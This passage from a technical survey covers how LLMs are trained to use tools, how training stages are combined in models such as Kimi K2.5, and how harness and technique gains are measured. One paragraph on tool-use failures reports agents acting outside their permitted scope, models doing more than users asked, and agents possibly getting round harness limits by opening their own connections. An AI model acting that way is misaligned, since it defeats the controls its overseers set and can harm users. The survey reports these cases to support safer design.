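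The tool also seems to help with problems that don't call for heavy calculation. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how far each Omni-MATH problem could be solved with a standard algorithm. The model with the tool had its largest lead on the most algorithmic problems, but it still led by about 9 points at 256 attempts on the least algorithmic ones. In the answers Lin and Xu read, the model sometimes used code to test a conjecture before trying to prove it, which may explain part of that lead.

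### Chained searches

Zhai and colleagues measure PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt can use the tool at most T times. This separates the value of more attempts from the value of more tool calls, which pass@k with a fixed set-up can't do. With T = 0, PASS@(k,T) is ordinary pass@k without the tool.

They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 encyclopedia questions. One learned by imitating example searches, and the other learned through GRPO, with a reward for correct answers. Half of the training questions needed two linked searches, like the one about the film director, and the rest compared two things that the model could look up separately. The search covered only ten paragraphs per question, two of them relevant. The table shows how many of 100 new questions that needed linked searches each version solved at least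 once in 64 attempts.

| Searches allowed | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 20 | 9 |
| 1 | 67 | 54 | 71 |
| 2 | 76 | 72 | 80 |
| 3 | 76 | 75 | 78 |
| 5 | 77 | 73 | 81 |

The untrained model solved 67 linked questions when given repeated attempts with one search each, although Zhai and colleagues argue that this is impossible because the second query depends on the first result. After reading one paragraph, the model could evidently recall or guess the rest often enough. The scores with no searches don't measure what the models knew. In that condition, the untrained model answered only 1.5% of comparison questions correctly per attempt, even though picking one of the two things would often be right. It probably kept trying to search, as the prompt told it to.

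With five searches allowed, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved four more questions than the untrained model, and the model trained by imitation solved four fewer. These differences are very little evidence that either method had an effect. Reinforcement learning gained five questions and lost one, and if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. Imitation gained three and lost seven, and a split at least that uneven would occur 34% of the time. Each model was also trained only once. A version saved shortly before the end of reinforcement learning solved 78 questions, one more than the untrained model. With three searches allowed, the net loss from imitation was only one question.

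The comparison between the two trained models is more convincing. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitation model didn't, and the imitation model solved one that the other didn't, a split that would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The imitation model may have done worse because training made its searches less varied. Over 64 attempts at a question, it tried about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with about 40 for the untrained model and 45 for the one trained with reinforcement learning.

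Zhai and colleagues attribute the advantage to the model's own exploration, since both versions trained on the same questions. But a program generated the imitation examples from a fixed template, and more varied examples might have done better. Imitation training also took 12 minutes, compared with about 55 hours for reinforcement learning. On comparison questions, which the template fitted well, imitation gave the best single-attempt accuracy, at 39.8%, ahead of reinforcement learning at 27.8% and the untrained model at 18.6%.

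### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. According to the University of Sydney (2026), nearly 1,000 experts contributed, and the organisers rejected any question that a leading model could already answer. When the exam came out in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 8%.

Some developers now report scores both with and without tools. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that reproduces the company's own results. Wizwand's *Reasoning & General on HLE* lists the February 2026 figures for the four open models.

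| Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.5% | 51.8% | 20.3 |
| GLM-5 | 30.5% | 50.4% | 19.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 24.8% | 42.8% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.1% | 40.8% | 15.7 |

The highest score with tools in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* is 70.0%, which Moonshot AI reported for its Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Measuring how much the tools added would also require a matching score for the same model without them.

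Tools help all five models in the table, but they help the strongest, Claude Mythos Preview, least. It may be able to recall much of what the others have to look up. Its test conditions could also explain some of the difference. People discuss the exam's questions online, so a search can turn up the answer itself. Anthropic blocked known sources, had another model check the transcripts for copied answers, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. Less careful testing would make the tools look more useful than they are.

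In the "with tools" setting, Claude Mythos Preview could run code as well as search. It could also use up to 3 million tokens per question, with the harness condensing its context every 50,000 tokens. Some of the gain may come from being able to use more tokens.

Comparisons across lists also need care. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that people often mix scores for the full exam with scores for its text-only questions. For example, Wizwand lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 28.4% without tools and 43.4% with them, but marks only the second figure as covering the full set, so the 15-point difference may not be due to tools alone. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now classes the original exam as a legacy test and uses a version called HLE-Diamond instead.

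Exams also reveal little about how well a model uses tools to take actions. AutomationBench tests models on business workflows. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported scores of 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the highest it reported, 51.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

### How tool use goes wrong

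A model may pick the wrong tool or fail to use one at all. On one hard AIME problem, Lin and Xu's model made no call in 4 of 16 attempts, although it had trained with the interpreter. If a search step chooses which tools to show the model, it may leave out the right one. Developers can find wrong or missing calls by comparing the harness's logs with a list of the tools that each test task needs. The list should include tasks that need no tools, to catch needless calls.

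Models can also fail by trusting a bad result. A program can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) describes a similar problem in Lean, where the compiler can check that a model's translation of a mathematical statement is well formed, but not that it means the same as the original. Bad results can also do harm later because they stay in the context. *PruneTIR* (2026) describes a method that removes failed tool interactions from the context while the model is working, with no further training. Evaluators can test how far a model trusts its tools by making a calculator return 112 for 17 × 6 and seeing whether the model notices.

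Errors then compound as the loop continues. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Opus 4.7 passed the first level of a game with a mistaken or incomplete idea of the rules, then based its strategy for the next level on that idea. (Newer models have since outscored both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.) Passing a step doesn't prove that the model understood it, so a harness can require the model to give a reason as well as a result before continuing.

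Long loops also require models to be reliable on easy steps, and ordinary accuracy scores tend to hide lapses in that reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on simple questions, each in four closely related versions. The top five models got 96–98% right on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and variants. The models worked without tools. An agent with tools might do better because it could check its work, or it might have more chances to make mistakes.

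Allowing a model more tool calls can even reduce its accuracy. On Zhai and colleagues' comparison questions, the untrained model's single-attempt accuracy was 31.6% with a limit of two searches and 18.6% with a limit of five. A higher limit doesn't have to reduce accuracy, since the model can leave searches unused, but this model evidently didn't stop when it had enough information. After reinforcement learning, accuracy fell only from 29.9% to 27.8%. Running the same tasks with several limits is a simple way to detect the problem.

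The most serious failures involve actions outside the permitted scope. Thezvi's *AI #188* reports that agents at leading developers took such actions in several incidents in 2026, and that OpenAI withdrew one planned model over alignment failures. A milder failure is doing more than the user asked for, which thezvi calls common in GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Instructions in the prompt are a weak safeguard, because the model may misread or ignore them. The harness carries out the calls, so developers can set firmer limits there. They can give the agent read-only access by default, restrict which addresses it can contact, and require a person's approval before it sends, buys or deletes anything. These limits hold only if the agent can't get around the harness, for example by running code that opens its own connection.

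## Fitting the stages into one model

Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all change the same parameters. Developers therefore have to choose an order, decide which skills to train together, and check that each new stage hasn't damaged skills learned earlier. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released in early 2026 and has since replaced with Kimi K3, is a useful example. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), covers every stage from architecture to tools and tests several of the choices separately.

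### The recipe of Kimi K2.5

Moonshot AI took a version of the text-only model Kimi K2 saved near the end of pretraining, attached an image encoder, and pretrained the two together.

| Stage | What training adjusts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Text pretraining of Kimi K2 | Language model | about 15 trillion |
| Training the encoder on images and video with text | Encoder | about 1 trillion |
| Joint pretraining, in sequences of 4,096 tokens | Both | about 15 trillion |
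| Mid-training, in sequences growing from 32,768 to 262,144 tokens | Both | 500 billion, then 200 billion |

The encoder began as a copy of SigLIP, a published image encoder. Moonshot AI paired it with a much smaller language model in place of K2 and trained the encoder to produce captions, transcribe text in pictures and locate objects. A short stage then trained only the layer that connects the encoder to K2. For video, the encoder averages groups of four frames, so four times as much video fits into the same context.

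According to third-party notes on its Kimi K3 report, Moonshot AI later found that it didn't need SigLIP, because an encoder trained from scratch did as well on vision tests and its training was more stable.

Since K2 uses about 32 billion parameters per token, adding vision through joint pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 operations, as much as K2's own pretraining. Through this extra training, K2.5 also processed far more text than K2, which may explain some of its better text scores.

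To decide when to introduce images, the developers compared three runs with the same total amounts of text and images, with images making up a tenth of all tokens. One run spread the images over the whole of training, another over the second half, and the third over the last fifth.

| Images start after | Image share from then on | Visual knowledge | Visual reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Code |
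|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | 10% | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| 50% | 20% | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| 80% | 50% | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

Introducing images early gave the best result in five of the six columns, with the clearest advantage in visual reasoning. The late run also had a much higher share of images once they were introduced, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of the image share.

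Moonshot AI did not fully follow the result. K2.5 used a constant mix of text and images throughout joint pretraining, but if K2's text pretraining is included, images arrived about halfway through, which is closer to the middle row of the table than to the top one. Xiaomi also starts with text. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Flash version trained on 26 trillion tokens of text and then 22 trillion that also included images, video and sound. The Pro version trained on 27 trillion tokens of text and then only 3 trillion of the mixed data. Developers evidently think an existing text model is a valuable enough starting point to justify introducing images later.

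In supervised fine-tuning, K2.5 learned from text examples alone how to reason and call tools, including a Python interpreter that can process image files. To count objects, for instance, it can write code that turns a picture into black and white and counts the separate shapes. *Kimi K2.5* reports that adding visual examples at this stage gave much worse results on visual agent tasks, possibly because good visual examples are scarce.

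*Mage-VL* (2026) tested the same idea with another training recipe. Text-only fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on images averaged 54.28% across 24 image benchmarks, better than the usual visual fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. But the text and visual examples came from different collections, so differences in their quality may matter as much as the absence of images.

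After fine-tuning on text alone, K2.5 sometimes ignored the image it was asked about. Moonshot AI corrected this with reinforcement learning on problems that require looking at the image, such as counting objects, reading charts and answering science questions that depend on diagrams. Many of the rewards give partial credit. A count scores higher the closer it is to the true number, and a transcription scores higher the fewer corrections it needs. Moonshot AI then ran reinforcement learning on text and images together, grouping tasks by ability, such as reasoning or coding, so that practice with one kind of input could help with the other.

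### Did practice with images improve text?

*Kimi K2.5* claims that the visual reinforcement learning also improved performance on text. Moonshot AI made all the measurements itself.

| Text benchmark | Before visual reinforcement learning | After it | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 84.7% | 86.4% | 87.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.3% | 86.4% | 87.6% |
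| LongBench v2 (questions about long texts) | 56.7% | 58.9% | 61.0% |

The gains amount to about four of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions and about 11 of LongBench v2's 503, and either could easily be chance. The gain on MMLU-Pro, roughly 200 of about 12,000 questions, is too large for that.

The cause is less clear. Moonshot AI suggests that visual practice made the model more certain on questions that require extracting structured information, such as counting. But the visual problems included mathematics and science, and any reinforcement learning on such problems might have taught the model to check its work or finish its answers. A fair control would give the same starting model an equal amount of reinforcement learning on text problems. The results are good evidence that visual training didn't lower these three scores, but much weaker evidence that the images themselves improved reasoning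 about text.

### Training the model to use helpers

Moonshot AI also trained K2.5 to divide a task among copies of itself that work in parallel. Reinforcement learning changed the coordinating model and left the helpers fixed. Training both at once would have made it hard to tell whether a failure came from a bad plan or a bad helper.

The coordinator tended to do all the work itself, so the developers rewarded it for creating helpers. That reward alone would encourage it to create many helpers with nothing useful to do, so they added another reward for finished subtasks. They reduced both rewards to zero during training, after which the coordinator was rewarded only for success at the whole task.

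On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, K2.5 scored 60.6% alone, 74.9% when the harness cleared old material from its context, and 78.4% with helpers. Clearing old material therefore gave most of the improvement.

Tools also raised K2.5's score on the Humanity's Last Exam questions that include an image, from 21.3% to 39.8%.

### Mixed training, stages in sequence, or specialists

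Training one skill after another is simple, and a later skill can build on an earlier one. For its 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models, the *K2-Horizon* team got a better coding specialist by starting from a version already trained on mathematics than by starting from the mid-trained model. The risk is that later training can weaken earlier skills. When Yin and colleagues trained a chat model on mathematics, it lost some of its chat gain on one test.

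Mixed training keeps rewarding every skill, so a change that improves coding but damages chart reading loses reward. *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Z.ai and Tsinghua University, describes one reinforcement learning run covering more than 30 kinds of task. Compared with the fine-tuned model, scores rose by 7.7 points on chart questions, 5.6 on a video test and 4.9 on operating a computer, but only 0.2 on a backend coding test. The team also found that skills interfered with each other less than in supervised fine-tuning, and that tasks that trained erratically alone became more stable in the mixture. Interference may be weaker because reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already writes, which takes smaller changes than imitating unfamiliar ones.

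Running such a mixture is difficult because a short sum and a long computer task take different amounts of time and need different checkers, yet their rewards must be comparable. Developers can avoid this by copying the model, training each copy on one domain with its own settings, and then combining the copies. If one copy's training goes wrong, they can retrain it without changing the others.

The quickest way to combine specialists is to merge their parameters. In the basic version, task arithmetic, a developer adds each specialist's changes to the common starting point:

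θ = θ₀ + Σ λ_i (θ_i − θ₀)

Here θ₀ holds the original parameters, θ_i holds those of specialist i, and λ_i sets how much of that specialist's change to keep. If one specialist raises a parameter by 0.02 and another lowers it by 0.02, equal λ values cancel both changes, even if each specialist's performance depends on its own change.

*K2-Horizon* used task arithmetic for its smallest model and a different merging method for its largest. The largest combined specialists in search, knowledge work, tool use and scientific reasoning, as well as in following instructions and declining to answer when unsure. The developers report that merging took a few minutes and kept most of each specialist's gains. The merged model still had gaps, such as trouble with unfamiliar harness formats, so they added a round of supervised fine-tuning. This took 8.6 days, compared with 4.7 for the reinforcement learning.

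Distillation combines specialists by using them as teachers for one student. Ordinary distillation, in which the student imitates the teachers' answers, never shows it what to do after one of its own mistakes, because a good teacher rarely makes the same ones. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and a teacher scores every token. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) gives the signal that replaces GRPO's advantage:

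A_t = log(π_teacher(y_t) / π_student(y_t))

Both probabilities are for token y_t, given the question and the answer so far. If the student gives a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, the signal is log 3, or +1.1. If the student gives it 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the signal is −2.3. Unlike GRPO, this method can penalise the exact step where the student went wrong.

By itself, the signal trains the student only to match the teacher. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 therefore adds a reward for the final result, which lets the student surpass its teachers.

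This approach has spread quickly. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) presents it as an alternative to merging parameters or imitating stored answers. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes five specialists for different kinds of coding and agent work that were later distilled into one model. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten teachers and compared probabilities across the whole vocabulary instead of only for the token the student chose. Third-party notes on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 report list nine specialists, divided by domain and reasoning effort.

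Many leading developers use distillation, which is some evidence that it works, but their models differ in too many other ways to show that it beats mixed training. A convincing test would train the same starting model both ways with equal compute, including the compute for the teacher models.

### How one stage undoes another

Each training stage optimizes only for its own tasks, so it can damage skills that its examples don't use. *GLM-5V-Turbo* reports such losses after broad reinforcement learning, especially in skills least related to the training tasks. When a skill is hard to train directly, the paper recommends training on a related task. For example, training the model to turn a picture of a page into code in one step also helped with longer coding sessions.

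Developers can also keep some older data in the mixture, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. The distillation of MiMo-V2.5 uses a frozen copy of the student as one of the teachers. On prompts where the specialists would push the student towards unfamiliar behaviour, the copy pulls it back towards its earlier behaviour.

Another approach is to train fewer parameters. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) trained the small model Kimi-VL on mathematics, then medicine, then satellite and aerial images, adjusting only the experts most associated with each subject. The final model averaged 48.0% across the three subjects, compared with 47.4% after training all parameters and 45.0% after training randomly chosen experts. On mathematics, which came first and had the most time to be forgotten, it scored 1.5 points higher than the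 fully trained model. These differences are small, and final scores alone don't measure how much each model forgot. That would also require each model's mathematics score right after the mathematics stage.

A model can also lose variety. When the *K2-Horizon* team applied its mathematics recipe to the 0.9-billion-parameter model, the model put nearly all its probability on a few continuations (entropy collapse), which left GRPO with little to compare. The team alternated between mathematics and coding instead. Long agent training made the 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models prone to repeating themselves in loops, so the team added a brief final stage that trained them on pairs of better and worse continuations taken from their own loops.

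Moonshot AI wanted shorter chains of thought, but the reward for brevity conflicted with the models' earlier training in long reasoning and undid part of it. Models trained under a strict token limit kept cutting their reasoning short on hard problems, even when they were later allowed more tokens.

*Kimi K2.5* describes a fix called Toggle, which alternates between training periods with and without a limit on answer length. When the limit is on, a correct answer that exceeds it earns no reward. The limit applies only to problems the model already solves more often than a set threshold, and it is based on the lengths of the model's own correct answers to each problem. In tests on Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier reasoning model, Toggle shortened answers by 25–30% on average with almost no loss in accuracy.

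### Regression tests between stages

A regression test repeats the same evaluation before and after a stage to find what got worse. It needs to include skills that the stage did not train, like Zouak and colleagues' test on true theorems. Sampling many answers per question shows whether they have become less varied, and running hard problems with several token limits shows whether the model no longer uses the extra tokens. Testing in an unfamiliar harness can expose the kind of gap that remained after the K2-Horizon merge. For mixed training, Z.ai labels every example with its source and tracks reward and pass@k for each source, so that a loss in one domain isn't missed because of a gain in another.

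Small losses in capability are hard to detect with a small test set. Suppose that after a new stage, a model correctly answers 30 of 500 questions that it previously got wrong, but misses 40 that it previously got right. Its score falls by 2 percentage points, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 28% of the time. With ten times as many questions and the same proportions, chance would very rarely produce such a split.

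Agent tests are expensive to repeat after every stage. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) used 14 models to look for cheap questions, drawn from 19 ordinary benchmarks, whose scores predict results on four agent benchmarks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-bench Verified costs about $1.19 per problem, or roughly $600 for the full set, whereas most of the ordinary benchmarks cost less than two cents per question. About 100 well-chosen questions predicted a new model's agent score to within 4 points on average, for less than 1% of the cost. Predictions of which of two models would do better were correct about 85% of the time.

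That is accurate enough to detect a collapse, but not a 2-point decline. The method also relies on patterns across different models. If a training stage breaks tool calls but leaves reasoning intact, the cheap questions may not reveal the damage unless they test tool calls. Developers therefore still need to run the full agent tests before release.

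## Measuring whether separate gains add up

A regression test shows what changed when a developer added a training stage, but not whether the stage would have helped as much without the others. To find out whether two techniques reinforce each other, researchers have to test the system with neither technique, with each one alone, and with both.

### The four-condition test

In an invented example, a developer gives a model a code interpreter, extra reinforcement learning, or both.

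| | No interpreter | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 50% | 80% |
| Extra training | 80% | 95% |

The interaction effect is the difference between the combined score and what the separate gains predict:

interaction = both − first alone − second alone + neither

The interaction here is 95 − 80 − 80 + 50 = −15 points. Each technique adds 30 points alone, but together they add only 45 instead of 60, so their gains overlap by 15 points.

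All four conditions need the same questions and the same compute. If the model with the interpreter uses twice as many tokens per question, the model without it should get the same number, perhaps by answering several times and submitting the most common answer. A model that skips the reinforcement learning should get an equal amount of some other training. Yin and colleagues' two-stage runs on mathematics and chat lacked this control.

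The interaction is also noisier than any single score because it combines the errors of all four scores. With 500 questions per condition and independent errors, its standard error is about 3.5 points, so an overlap of 15 points is clear, but one of 5 could easily be due to chance.

### The scale can decide the answer

Adding the two gains in the example predicts a score of 110%, which is impossible. Log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success p/(1 − p), avoid this problem. A score of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 80% means 4 to 1, so each technique multiplies the odds by 4. Together they should give 16 to 1, or 94.1%. The actual score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, slightly better than predicted. The interaction is therefore ln(19/16) = +0.17 in log-odds, compared with −15 points in raw scores. With 500 questions per condition, the standard error of the log-odds interaction is about 0.27,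 so the result is compatible with no interaction.

Percentage points are the right scale when every solved task has the same value. A company with 1,000 support requests would solve 300 more with the first technique and another 150 by adding the second, and it can compare each gain with the price of the technique. Log-odds are usually better for judging whether two techniques work independently, especially when scores are close to 0% or 100%.

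But log-odds can also distort how techniques seem to interact. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model gets each step right 80% of the time, and each of two techniques independently halves the errors. The model completes the whole task 1.2% of the time with neither technique, 12.2% with either one, and 35.8% with both. Adding the gains in percentage points predicts 23.2% with both, so the techniques seem to reinforce each other. Adding them in log-odds predicts 62.2%, so the techniques seem to overlap. On individual steps they do neither, because the error rate falls from 20% to 10% with one technique and to 5% with both. When researchers know how a task breaks down into steps, they should measure the interaction on those steps.

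A benchmark's ceiling can make two techniques appear to overlap. In the first example, only 20 points remain after the first technique, so the second can't add 30 however well it works. Log-odds account for a ceiling at 100%, but not for a lower one caused by faulty questions. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect system scores about 95%. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using harder questions and checking the grading, so that the combined score stays well below the maximum. Publishing all four scores lets readers calculate the interaction on whichever scale they need.

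### A common currency for techniques

A third scale, compute-equivalent gain, measures an improvement by how much training compute would have to increase to match it. Independent gains multiply on this scale. In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues made the first broad attempt to use it to compare different techniques, covering tools, prompting, scaffolding (programs that organise several model calls), ways of choosing among candidate solutions, and better fine-tuning data. Many of the techniques were worth 5 to 20 times more training compute on relevant benchmarks, with a one-time cost typically below 1% of the cost of pretraining.

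Each figure comes from finding a small model with the technique that outperformed a larger model without it, then dividing the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's. For example, a 6-billion-parameter model outperformed a 175-billion-parameter one on school mathematics when a second model, called a verifier, chose the best of the smaller model's 100 attempts. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 26.

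When no such pair existed, Davidson and colleagues sometimes estimated the gain from a scaling trend. In one case, better feedback for the verifier raised accuracy by 8 points, while 200 times more training compute raised it by 20 points. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the better feedback is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8. This method can give absurd results where larger models barely improve. For Minerva, a mathematics model, the estimated combined gain from fine-tuning and majority voting was a factor of 1.2 million on one benchmark, which they themselves thought implausible.

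Their method also favours high estimates, because they usually kept the largest gain from the valid comparisons on each benchmark. Chain-of-thought prompting was worth at least 9 on several tests of Google's PaLM models, but the largest PaLM had trained on too little text for its size, which made it easier to match. When they repeated the estimate with other models, they got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight tests. (The eighth gave no meaningful figure, because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.)

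Multiplying such figures would be a mistake even if each were exact. Three gains of 20 would multiply to 8,000, but the gains often come from different benchmarks, and techniques tested on the same benchmark may fix the same errors. For instance, a calculator and a verifier can both prevent a wrong sum. Multiplication is safer when each gain measures what a technique adds to the ones before it. InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 multiplies a factor of 30 for supervised fine-tuning by a further 130 for adding RLHF. This calculation still assumes that models improve with size at the same rate before and after fine-tuning.

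Davidson and colleagues suspected that combined gains fall well below the product of the separate gains, but had too little data to check. In a follow-up for the organisation SaferAI, Eli and Joel also found the data insufficient and called for experiments on how well techniques combine. Gundlach and colleagues later ran such an experiment on network components and measured a combined gain of 7.9×, compared with the 21.7× expected from the separate gains. The Carnegie Mellon researchers' 10.8% gain from mid-training before reinforcement learning doesn't show whether gains add up, because they compared two ways of using the same budget.

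In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that runs a loop with one command-line tool. They added five components separately and then together: structured file tools, context compression, a to-do list, helper agents, and instructions that the model can load when needed. On 200 tasks that required generating a whole code repository, the file tools and task-specific helpers gave the most consistent gains, while compression and general-purpose helpers sometimes reduced performance. The full combination added 7.4 points for one model and 6.2 for another. This design measures the total gain but can't identify which components help or hinder each other. Testing every combination would take 32 conditions.

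### Comparing harnesses on the same model

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, run with different harnesses under common conditions. A harness built for the benchmark outperformed a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software bugs. On a web-browsing test, Claude models did better with one harness and OpenAI models with another.

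METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found much less difference. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's own harnesses with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent that shares its name with the 2021 model. METR's default harness for Claude Opus 4.5 was ReAct, in which the model takes an action, reads the result and repeats. Its default for GPT-5 was Triframe, in which copies of the model propose and rate several actions before each step.

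METR resampled its results many times to see how often each harness did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its preliminary result. The comparison may still underestimate the commercial harnesses, because their designers expect a user to check in. GPT-5 with Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

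On CORE-Bench Hard, by contrast, Claude Code made a large difference to Opus 4.5. The leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page and the developers' post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* together supply a real four-condition test, with two models and two harnesses:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |

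Compared with Opus 4.1 running in CORE-Agent, switching only the model to Opus 4.5 lowered the score by 9 points, and so did switching only the harness to Claude Code. Switching both raised it by 27 points. The interaction is about +44 points, or 20 of the 45 tasks. Because Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 and hurt Opus 4.1, no change of scale could make the two effects additive. More compute is an unlikely explanation, because Opus 4.5 cost $87 to run with Claude Code and $169 with CORE-Agent.

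The exact size of the interaction is uncertain because each score comes from a single run, and sampling error alone gives it a standard error of about 14 points. With high reasoning effort, the best score listed for Opus 4.1 is 42.2%, and using that as the starting point would reduce the interaction to about 36 points. The benchmark's grading also lowered the top score. Opus 4.5's score with Claude Code rose to 95% after the developers corrected errors affecting eight tasks and removed one impossible task.

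The developers suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. METR's result fits the second explanation slightly better, since Opus 4.5 did no better with Claude Code than with a plain loop. But METR used different tasks, so the tuning explanation remains possible.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) extends the four-condition test to any number of models and harnesses. It splits the variation in scores into average differences between models, average differences between harnesses, the interaction between model and harness, and differences between repeated runs. For the four CORE-Bench scores, models and harnesses each account for 21% of the variation and the interaction for 58%, though the interaction figure also includes noise because each score comes from a single run. The paper counts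 the interaction as part of the "harness share", which would raise that share to 79%. The models' share would also be 79% if it included the interaction, so this measure alone can't show that the harness mattered more than the model.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models with Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and another coding harness, OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs unchanged to separate harness effects from noise. On the 45 hardest tasks from SWE-bench Verified, switching harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same harness also changed a median of 13%. On 445 other tasks, the scores for Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, averaged over the four models tested, differed by 0.2 points.

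Some pairings did show an effect. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't continue answers that reached the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. A result for one model therefore may not hold for another. Comparisons on few tasks can also miss real differences. With 45 tasks, a comparison detects a true difference of about 12 points only half the time.

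*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) similarly attributes 0.3% of the variation in outcomes to the harness, 2.7% to the model and 32% to the task. It tested only three models, all strong, and including a weak one would have raised the model's share. The harness affected token use more than it affected outcomes. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

These small differences are consistent with the large ones on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case from that leaderboard where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a specialised coding harness and 34% with the general-purpose one. A harness poorly suited to the task can waste much of a model's ability, while several competent harnesses may give nearly the same result.

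### Do harness gains shrink as models improve?

If a harness mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses, better models should need it less. Hu and colleagues found this pattern in published results for software repair. OpenHands, a more elaborate harness than mini-SWE-agent, outscored it by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with a stronger model.

Part of such a decline may come from measuring success in percentage points. A harness that doubles the odds of success adds 17 points to a model that starts at 50%, 9 points to one that starts at 80%, and 2 points to one that starts at 95%. To show that a harness has become less useful, researchers need tasks on which the stronger model also has plenty of room to improve.

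On more open-ended work, Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Only the stronger models could reliably use OpenCode's extra features when generating repositories or completing varied tasks with existing ones. The CORE-Bench result fits this pattern. Yet *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports large gains for weak models in harnesses that stronger models had built, partly because ordinary code took over some steps and enforced a strict answer format. A harness can replace a skill that a weak model lacks, or let a strong model use a skill it already has. Only the gains from replacing a missing skill should fade as models improve.

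Training can also reduce the need for a harness. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) hypothesizes that post-training now teaches models to recover from failed steps and decide when to stop, which harnesses used to handle. In *Harness Annealing*, Yang, Chai and Wen (2026) tested a related idea by training models on successful examples from progressively weaker harnesses. With tools alone, some of the trained versions scored nearly as well as the original models did with the full harness. But those were selected versions, and further training didn't always help.

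An optimised harness can also raise an agent's single-attempt accuracy while making it less able to solve harder problems, as *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes. Measuring pass@k with both the original and the optimised harness would reveal such a trade-off.

### How attribution goes wrong

When techniques overlap, the order in which a developer adds them determines how much each appears to add. In the invented example at the start, whichever technique comes first adds 30 points and the other adds 15. A list of successive improvements therefore doesn't show how much each technique would add alone.

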